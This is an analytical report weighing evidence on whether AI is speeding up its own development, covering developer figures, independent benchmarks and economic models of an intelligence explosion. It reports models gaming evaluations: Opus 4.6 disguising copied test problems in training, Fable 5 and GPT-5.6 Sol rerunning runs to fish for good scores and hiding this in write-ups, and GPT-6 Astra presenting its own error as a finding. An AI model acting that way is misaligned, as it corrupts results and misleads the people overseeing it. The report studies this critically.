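Agents that help build OpenAI's models are doing several times as much work as before, but so far the models are not improving several times as fast. iXBT reports that agent-workdays at OpenAI rose from 0.5 to 5.7 per researcher per day, about elevenfold. OpenAI tracks its models with an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On that index, its models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI estimates a trend of 14 points a year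 since late 2024. The comparison is rough because the two periods overlap and the two versions of the index differ, but it suggests that progress has sped up by roughly 17%.

Anthropic's numbers show a similar gap. In informal Slack polls, staff using its most capable internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as without AI, The Indian Express reported in November. METR, which examined the company's internal data, estimated that its models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

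The 12-fold and twofold figures could both be right. By Amdahl's law, if about 55% of the work became 12 times faster and the rest did not change, the whole would become twice as fast. The baselines also differ, since staff compared themselves with having no AI, whereas METR compared Anthropic's pace with the company's pace between March 2024 and October 2025, when AI was already helping. Later improvements to a model may also be harder to find, in which case a company needs more effort every year to keep up the same pace.

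The index measures progress directly, but METR warns, according to Infobae, that it may exaggerate how much models have improved at other tasks, because it covers tasks whose results are easy to verify. A doubling on such an index is still much better evidence of RSI than a count of agents or lines of code, because RSI requires AI's work to improve the next model, and those counts would rise even if it didn't.

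Most of these measurements also rely on the company or its own model to judge the results. Anthropic used Claude to judge whether coding sessions had succeeded and whether Claude had picked the better next step. Anthropic's staff rated their own productivity. OpenAI announced that it had met its own target for a research intern. A sceptic would expect such grades to be too high, since both companies benefit from appearing close to a breakthrough.

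Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In the only outside check of such an assessment, METR compared the public report with a private version and other internal data. It found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

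This may have been an honest mistake, since Anthropic later told investors that it had been slow to notice when its development sped up. But a risk report also creates different incentives from a product launch, because a high figure brings the company closer to the threshold in its own safety framework. A company's errors may therefore understate its progress as well as exaggerate it.

METR's review has limits too. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it depends on them for access, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential. Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying it submitted a report of about 100 pages. The public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

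Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. This is a reasonable argument against publishing the details, but a weaker one against showing them in confidence to a second group of reviewers, who could say whether they interpret the evidence the same way as the first.

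## How well AI does AI research in independent tests

Outside researchers can avoid redactions and self-grading by setting the tasks and marking the results themselves. They mostly test publicly available models, which may be months behind those inside Anthropic or OpenAI, so their scores can understate what a developer's own agents can do. The scores can also overstate how well AI does research, because tests are easiest to run on problems with clear instructions and an automatic check, and few research problems have either.

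### How long a task AI can finish

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of this kind. It is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person needs rather than how long the model takes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of its software, machine-learning and security tasks as fast as they can. It sets each task's length at the geometric mean of their successful times. Each model then attempts every task six times.

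METR fits a logistic curve to the results to estimate the chance of success at each task length. In its simplest form, the curve is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*), where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. If a model has a horizon of two hours and *k* is 1, the curve predicts success on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

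The 50% success rate is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so running it again after a failure would often not have helped.

Time horizons have grown from about two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about two hours for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, about 12 for Opus 4.6 and at least 16 for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. A forum analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, puts more recent growth at about tenfold a year,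 or a doubling roughly every three and a half months. It forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute spending.

METR's tasks are now too easy to show clearly whether that has happened. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Locating the 50% point on the curve requires tasks that models sometimes fail. The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and METR acknowledges in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that even the enlarged set has relatively few tasks that the latest models can't do. With so few failures, results on a handful of tasks could determine whether a model's estimated horizon is 16 hours or 40.

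A 16-hour horizon also doesn't mean a model can do two days of a researcher's job. METR's tasks are self-contained, and its contractors start with little background, so a "two-hour" task might take less time for someone who knows the project. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their performance drops substantially when METR judges the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

OpenAI's internal figures suggest that the difference is large. In October its agents finished only 35% of the company's own four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided, although an independent test had found that Mythos Preview, a model from April, had a time horizon at least twice that long. The comparison is loose because the models and the ways of estimating task length differ, but here the developer's own results are less impressive than those of the independent test.

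### Training a small model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents can improve another model, a part of AI R&D that RSI would need. Each agent received a small "base" model, which had been through little more than pretraining, and had to raise that model's score on one of seven tests covering subjects such as mathematics, coding and health advice. The agent had internet access and ten hours on a single chip. It had to find its own data, write the training code and hand in a trained model. Four base models and seven tests made 28 combinations.

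The base models averaged 7.5%, and the best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, raised this to 23.2%. The versions that the models' own developers trained and released averaged 51.1%. Part of the agents' gain was easy to get, because base models often fail by answering in the wrong format. Showing them a few worked examples, without any training, raised their average to 18.1%. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions, but to find further progress much harder.

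By November 2026, agents had passed that point. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a paper from several Chinese institutions and Alibaba, reports scores of 36.2% for OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.0% for its own system. The best agent in November had closed about 72% of the gap between the base models and the human-made versions, up from about 36% in March.

Humans and agents each had an advantage in this comparison. The developers of the official versions used far more computing time than the agents had, but they were building general assistants, while each agent could train a model for a single test. This helps explain how one agent got a small Google model to 89% on a test of calling software functions, while Google's own version scored 67%. A company could not release a model trained that narrowly, but it could use the agents' skill at such training to fix one weakness at a time.

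Agents were weakest at reconsidering their approach. In the March tests every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and most spent their time revising the same kind of script. TrainExplorer gave its agents a library of more than 300 research papers to choose methods from and had them change one component at a time, so the agents could tell which changes helped. With the same underlying model, this raised the score from 31.7% to 39.0%. Some of the weakness therefore comes from how people set agents up, and better software can fix that part without a smarter model, although in this case people identified the problem and designed the fix.

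Opus 4.6, the top scorer in March, also broke the rules most often. Rank and colleagues' automated judge flagged it 12 times in 84 runs for contamination, meaning the use of test material in training. In one case the agent renamed functions in a way that disguised copied test problems. Agents lost their gains on flagged runs, but the judge may have missed some cases. If agents were training a real successor, an undetected trick like this would leave the company with a model that only looked better than the last.

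### From a passing score to usable work

SWE-bench, a widely used coding test, gives a model a real problem from an open-source software project and counts its code as correct if it passes the project's automated tests. In March 2026 METR asked people who maintain such projects whether they would accept code that had passed. They rejected about half of it, for reasons such as poor quality and breaking the project's conventions. Rejected code can still be useful, since a human contributor would normally get comments and a chance to revise. But someone has to read it and send it back, and the benchmark score doesn't account for that time.

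METR had already found a larger mismatch in a 2025 trial with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. According to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, AI models from early 2025 made the developers 19% slower, although they believed that AI had sped them up.

METR's 2025 result is now out of date. Its follow-up, published in February 2026, suggested a speedup, but METR considered the estimate unreliable because many developers withheld tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI. AI probably helped a lot with those tasks, so the follow-up may well have understated the benefit. The 2025 trial is still a reason to distrust staff polls such as Anthropic's.

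Epoch AI has tested models more directly, by giving them its own staff's work and marking the results by the standard it applies to employees. The first round used six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported in October that the work of the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the marking criteria. They count this as failure, since Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work if a person had submitted it.

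*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in the November round and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data center. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, so the index did not show their 17-point difference on this work.

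The lack of any pass is less damning than it sounds, because Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task from the evaluation. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the group now partly automates that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models master, models will always appear to fail everything left. Epoch AI also does research *about* AI, which overlaps with a frontier developer's work but doesn't include training frontier models.

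How the models failed is more relevant to RSI than their pass rate. On research tasks they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. In a pilot experiment in the October round, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those blanks as a key finding about the models' abilities. A person could have fixed the limit in minutes, but only after noticing that the finding was false.

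### Whole research projects

In March 2026, *Nature* published a paper on the AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI that automates nearly the whole process of machine-learning research. According to The Brighter Side's *The AI Scientist takes a big step toward end-to-end automation*, the system proposes ideas and plans, writes code, runs experiments, drafts a paper with citations, and then scores the paper with an automated reviewer. In 2025, the team submitted three papers the system had written to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One of them, which reported that a promising technique had not worked, received scores of 6, 7 and 6. These were high enough for acceptance, but the team withdrew the paper as planned because an AI had written it.

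This was a first, but passing was not very hard because the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, against 32% for the main conference. The team judged that none of the three papers met the main conference's standard. If each paper had an independent 70% chance of acceptance, at least one would get in 97% of the time, and about two would get in on average. The system therefore did somewhat worse than three ordinary submissions would on average, even though people had picked the most promising papers from its output. Three papers are too few for a firm conclusion.

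Peer review is also inconsistent. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which NeurIPS, another leading conference, had two committees review the same papers. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been run again. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

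Kirgis and colleagues, based mainly at Princeton and the UK AI Security Institute, therefore ran what they call shadow evaluations. They gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and credits for computing. The researchers behind those papers, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the results. They scored one of the agents' papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

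The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to those of the human authors. They dismissed those ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Within ten hours both agents had given up their most ambitious aims, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also sent drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and identified many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing work, and didn't use the criticism to change the direction of the research.

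The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have favoured their own way of answering the question. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the results, acknowledges that the study's leaders are known for a particular position in the debate on RSI, and says they recruited collaborators who don't all share it. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software produced nearly all the same failures, so they are not specific to one company's model.

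Epoch AI's InnovationEval scores AI research by a numerical measure instead of reviewers' judgments. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe giving Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each (equivalent to one chip running for 3,000 hours) to invent a new method for the later stages of training. They compared the results with a method from a recent paper by human researchers, which neither model had seen. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% once Owen and Bye accounted for how much it slowed training.

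Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to produce a good score. Their reasoning showed that they knew this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol omitted them from its own.

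Some newer models had apparently memorized the human paper and still could not match its results. Fable 5.1 began to implement the method, ran several experiments that went badly, and abandoned it. This is evidence that agents still struggle with parts of research other than coming up with the idea.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* reports different results from a much larger study, in which 936 agents worked for 12 weeks and published 936 studies. The agents chose their own hypotheses and designs within broad themes set by people. In a blind comparison with recent human papers, their work scored higher on rigour and clarity. But only 20% of their studies introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human ones. The rigour may be partly superficial, since agents that reviewed only a paper's text often missed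 errors in its code that running the code revealed.

### Which parts of the loop are missing

| Part of the work | Best outside evidence | How direct it is |
|---|---|---|
| Doing a well-specified task | Half of tasks that take a person 16 hours or more | Measured, at the limit of METR's tasks |
| Raising a small model's score | 39.0%, against 51.1% for human-made versions | Measured |
| Inventing a training method | 15% of a human paper's gain | Measured against one paper |
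| Judging results and changing course | Inflated write-ups, early dismissal of good ideas | Observed in a few projects |
| Choosing what is worth studying | Few new concepts in agents' studies | Mostly inferred |
| Projects lasting many months | No test | Inferred |

Nobody outside the companies has tested whether an agent can decide what a frontier developer should work on next. People supplied the question in the shadow evaluations and InnovationEval, and even the 936 agents worked within given themes. The agents' preference for small variations on existing benchmarks suggests they would choose poorly, but choosing a direction for a company's whole compute budget is a different task.

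The evidence on long projects is mostly extrapolation. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including Pachocki of OpenAI and Clark of Anthropic, cite tentative projections in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI will automate months-long AI R&D projects by mid-2028. The projections may be right, but they assume that a trend in shorter tasks will hold for projects in which an early mistake can waste months. The agents in the shadow evaluations had trouble recovering from early mistakes within six days.

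These results can be reconciled with the companies' figures. Claude can "lead" 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D under human supervision and still fail at projects it has to steer alone. Its agents succeeded on the weak-to-strong task, but that task had a fixed score to raise, much like PostTrainBench. Kirgis and colleagues mention OpenAI's July announcement that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. That is plausible for a model that scored 36.2% on PostTrainBench, if people chose the methods and caught the errors.

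Outside tests conflict more sharply with OpenAI's announcement that its automated research intern can do some tasks lasting days. They support this for well-defined tasks but give little reason to trust an agent's account of what it found. OpenAI may have better models than the testers had, or better ways of using them. Kirgis and colleagues tested Opus 4.8, and by the time they published their study in August, Anthropic had already finished training an internal model known as Model 2. Repeating the shadow evaluations on a developer's internal models would show how much of the conflict is due to better models.

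RSI may also be possible without agents that do open-ended research well. If developers can make models much better just by raising scores that a computer can check, the fast progress on PostTrainBench matters more than the two rejected papers. The researchers who led the shadow evaluations expect this approach to bring faster progress on narrow goals such as efficiency, but not broad RSI. They concede that their study does not settle whether RSI depends on open-ended research.

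## Whether the loop would speed itself up

If AI agents could do all of a developer's research, including the open-ended parts, progress would speed up. It might not keep speeding up, because each improvement could be harder to find than the last. Economists compare how fast the supply of automated researchers grows with how fast the remaining problems get harder. Progress accelerates without extra chips or people if the supply grows faster, but if the difficulty does, automation gives research a large boost that slowly wears off.

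### The basic formula

Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI labour a given stock of chips can run, and let *R* be the total research effort ever put into improving that software. The simplest model assumes that *A* = *R*^*r*, where *r* is the returns to research effort. Each doubling of *R* then brings *r* doublings of *A*. Doubling *R* makes software about 2.8 times as efficient if *r* is 1.5, but only about 1.7 times as efficient if *r* is 0.8.

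Once AI does all the research, each doubling of software efficiency, *A*, doubles the rate at which a company adds to *R*. But each doubling also takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before. Together, these effects multiply the growth rate of *A* by 2^(1 − 1/*r*) at each doubling. The table shows the results if one doubling takes 12 months.

| *r* | Next doubling | The one after | The one after that |
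|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9.5 months | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 14.3 months | 17.0 | 20.2 |

With an *r* of 1.5, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 58 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this. The formula could still describe a period of very fast growth before growth reaches some limit.

Researchers use *r* in different ways. Chan and colleagues define it as λ/β, where λ describes how much research speeds up when more researchers work at once, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of research. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β), which matches the simple formula only when λ is 1. Ord's *r* is 1 + λ − β, so the 1.5 in the table would be about 1.33 in his paper. Under both definitions, progress accelerates when *r* is above 1,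 but values other than 1 are not interchangeable between them.

### Estimates of *r*

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues rely on estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Ho and Whitfill used historical data from three subfields of AI to estimate how software progress had responded to research labour. They measured progress by training efficiency (the compute needed to train a model to a given level) and labour by the number of people publishing papers in the subfield.

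Their central values for *r* run from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold. The 90% intervals are much wider, at 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last excludes a loop that slows down. Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

Chan and colleagues average the central values to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace of software progress. If nothing else slowed it down, AI progress would be ten times faster than today after about a year and a half.

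A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, since it means that doubling the number of researchers makes research about 2.6 times as fast. Ord's model caps λ at 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ were 1 and *r* stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17, a modest change compared with the uncertainty in *r*.

Companies' compute grew very quickly over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers in these estimates may have come from bigger machines. For example, the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, helps much more at large scale than at small scale. With a fixed stock of chips, *r* would probably be lower. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, and including them would raise *r*.

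Training efficiency may also not be the right measure, because the size of an automated workforce depends most directly on how efficiently a finished model runs. Nobody knows whether research into running models more efficiently yields the same returns. Finally, these economic models have been tested mostly on technologies that improve by a few per cent a year, and an intelligence explosion would be far outside that range.

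### More researchers, harder ideas

Diminishing returns are the first of four obstacles that Chan and colleagues consider. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping progress steady has taken more and more researchers. They reply that automation could increase the supply of researchers far faster than it ever grew in those fields.

By one estimate, OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day. In one test of AI research, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, the chips could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models. OpenAI would also have to divert chips from serving customers to run that many AI researchers.

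Employing millions of researchers usefully is another problem. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements in sequence. Some AI experiments likewise depend on the results of earlier ones. Copies of one model also tend to share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein working with Bohr.

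The standard formulas put no ceiling on how much research a field can usefully do at once. Trammell adds one, which rises as people and AI develop better ways to divide and coordinate the work. If the ceiling rises as fast as the supply of researchers, the usual conclusions hold. If it rises somewhat more slowly, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises more slowly still, automation speeds up progress but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely. An *r* above 1 would therefore no longer be enough to predict an explosion, though an *r* below 1 would still rule one out on fixed inputs.

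### The compute bottleneck

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Whether much more AI labour could make up for a fixed supply of chips depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, and companies respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2. When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, so more thought can replace some experiments. When σ is below 1, they are complements, like buses and drivers, where hiring more drivers helps little once every bus has one.

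*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the staff, wages and computing of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It gets opposite answers from two models.

If the raw amount of compute is what matters, σ is about 2.6. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee, as they would if it could replace labour. In that case, a limited supply of chips would not prevent an explosion, which would require only that λ exceed β.

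If progress depends on the number of experiments near the size of the best current models, the estimate of σ is about −0.1. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. Frontier models grew so fast that an experiment at their scale became more expensive relative to wages, even as chips got cheaper, but the companies did not respond by relying more on people. With σ below 1, a software-only explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu think this implausible, because human researchers alone could then set off an explosion.

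Whether the loop would speed itself up depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with frontier models. Suppose a company's research chips can handle ten full-scale tests. If its software becomes twice as efficient, the company could run twenty tests of the same kind. But if it uses the improvement to train a more ambitious model, and tests must match that model's scale to be informative, each test needs as much computing power as before. The company can still run only ten tests, no matter how many AI researchers it has.

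Small tests could relieve the shortage if they reliably predicted large-scale results. If a test a thousandth of the size were good enough, the company could run 10,000 instead of ten. That would be a one-off gain, so AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests for the loop to keep accelerating. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already extrapolate some results from very small models, but they accept that others may appear only at frontier scale.

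The data cannot show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and had to guess many of the wages. They also assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in that ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but they warn that if it changed over the decade, the estimate based on frontier experiments could be badly wrong.

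A σ below 1 could also allow a large acceleration. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a case equivalent to a σ of about 0.83. With unlimited AI labour and no extra chips, software progress would level off at about 30 times today's pace. If labour and chips are weighted equally, the maximum speed-up is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)), so a σ of 0.5 would allow only a doubling and a σ near zero almost no speed-up. The difference matters for policy because even a speed-up limited to thirtyfold would be an intelligence explosion by most definitions.

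Data could run short as well. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Developers increasingly address this with reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can check. AI research suits this method unusually well because an agent can change some code and quickly measure whether training got faster. In biology, the check may be a slow and expensive laboratory experiment, so an AI that accelerated its own development might not improve as quickly at biology.

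### Tasks that stay hard to automate

Most of these formulas assume that AI can already do all the research. Until it can, the tasks people still do limit how fast research can go, as Amdahl's law describes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates the share of research tasks AI can do from how efficiently it does them. Models that combine the two imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If that is wrong, making existing agents more efficient cannot replace making them more capable. The paper's model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so it could still be too optimistic.

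Partial automation may speed up progress only temporarily. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two necessary processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half the compute, making one infinitely efficient would only double the efficiency of the whole system. Some improvements also have fixed limits. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

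Chan and colleagues reply that bottlenecks need not stop an explosion if automation reaches the remaining tasks quickly enough. This holds in the models, but it depends on much of what sceptics doubt, and Chan and colleagues say they lack data on which tasks will stay difficult. In the outside tests, agents were much better at engineering than at recognising a bad result or changing course. If that gap persists, people would remain the bottleneck even as the rest of the work sped up.

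### Training runs and the length of the loop

Training a frontier model can take three months or more, and adding researchers does not by itself shorten the run. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the third doubling of software efficiency would take less than three months, and the ninth about two weeks. If every improvement had to wait for a three-month training run, each run would by then have to produce about six doublings, a 64-fold gain, to keep up that pace.

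Developers can avoid some of this waiting by improving an existing model after pretraining or by making training more efficient. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much either can achieve.

Ord's main contribution is to put this delay into the mathematics. He defines the generation time as the time needed to go once around the loop. In the usual equations, better software helps with the next improvement instantly, so any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a definite date. Real improvements come in steps, and if each step takes at least a month, a company can complete only finitely many by any given date, however large each one is.

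He takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If computers double in speed every two years, and AI running on those computers does all the work of improving them, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. If each doubling must take at least a month, the acceleration ends when it reaches that limit. Speed then doubles every month, which is still very fast, but the growth is only exponential.

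Ord therefore thinks explosive growth would most likely accelerate for a period, settle into a fast exponential and eventually level off. People worried about speed would still have reason to worry, because even without a singularity, a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

Ord's result also makes forecasting harder. Forecasters cannot tell from a period of rising growth rates whether an explosion will continue, because that depends on how far generation times can eventually fall. Measurements of *r* are still evidence, but Ord would also look at the length of the loop.

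### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already helps enough to keep progress accelerating if a company stops adding staff and chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Anthropic's pace recently doubled, but that doesn't show self-sustaining acceleration because the company was also adding people and compute.

The loop can be divided into three links: better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage rise in its output when its input rises by 1%. The strength of the loop is the product of the three elasticities, and acceleration sustains itself when that product is above 1.

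They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and put the link from algorithms to capability at about 6.5. They set the link from effort to algorithms at 1, because both research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have roughly tripled each year. The remaining link, from capability to effort, must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. So a model that scores one point higher on the index, which is the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, has to add about 15% to research effort.

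The closest thing to a measurement of the loop's strength is the fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's staff reported. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, when AI had little clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude's score rose by 16 points between that model and Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which implies a loop strength of about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, so the real strength over that period was probably lower.

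The threshold is much less certain than it looks, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. The table varies that rate and keeps the other assumptions the same.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 6 times | 9% |
| 10 times | 7% |

All four rates are published estimates. The lowest covers pretraining at the frontier, and Genewein and colleagues cite the sixfold rate for modern models. Cunningham and colleagues attribute the tenfold rate, which covers every stage of development, to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. At the sixfold yearly rate, the loop would already be about at the threshold, and at the tenfold rate it would be past the threshold. Their conclusion that the loop is still too weak therefore depends on choosing an estimate from the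 middle of the range.

The loop also seems to be getting stronger. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in March and a twelvefold gain in polls that became public in November. If the index rose by about nine points over that period, in line with its recent trend, the increase from fourfold to twelvefold works out at about 13% per point. METR gave those polls very little weight, so the increase is a reason to keep measuring, not a sign that the threshold is close. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and that the evidence for any one bottleneck is not overwhelming.

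Even a self-sustaining loop might improve only some abilities. The loop depends on AI getting better at finding more efficient algorithms, a task with quick and clear feedback. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration like this is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Mathematics and software could then advance very quickly while AI remained mediocre at work that is hard to check.

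### Loops through chips and money

These calculations mostly hold the supply of chips fixed, but better AI also brings in revenue, which pays for more chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model the economy as a network in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Feedback loops that would each fade away alone can then together sustain growth.

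In their version, Cunningham and colleagues add the strengths of the loops together. If the software loop has a strength of 0.56, the economic loops would have to supply another 0.44 to bring the total to 1. Nobody has good estimates of the economic loops' strengths, partly because developers pay for much of their compute with investors' money rather than revenue.

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI. In the simulation, full automation of software research, with only 5% automation in other sectors, led to a singularity within six years. This shows that a weak software loop doesn't rule out explosive growth, but there is little reason to trust the date, because it depends on software research being fully automated and because Ord's argument about generation times applies to the singularity itself.

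Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, compared with about 65% for the loop through better chip designs and manufacturing methods and about 80% for the loop through building more chips. These figures are the authors' judgements. The two hardware loops, which they consider more likely to work, are also slow, and this gives opponents time to intervene. Local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

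A small group of people works on these questions. Whitfill co-wrote three of the studies described here, and Davidson helped write both the network model and the paper by Chan and colleagues that cites it. Their agreement that an explosion is possible is therefore weaker support than the same conclusion from separate teams would be. They disagree about compute, and more data could help settle that.

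### What the companies could measure

Much of the missing information is in developers' financial records. To estimate the returns to research, economists need to know how a company divides its research budget between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on spending on these AI systems. In July OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Without the starting share, outsiders can't tell whether these agents now use a large part of the budget.

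Companies could also publish how much compute they used to train recent models. Public estimates have been poor since 2024, which is one reason the figures for algorithmic progress vary so widely. Ord suggests that frontier developers report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Tracking these times over successive models would show whether automation is shortening the loop or only producing more work within each cycle.

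Experiments would help most in measuring how much a shortage of compute slows research. A developer could randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. This would be expensive with people, but AI agents could replace some of the staff. Trammell proposes setting larger and larger groups of agents to work on one problem, such as training a small model more efficiently, to find the point where extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

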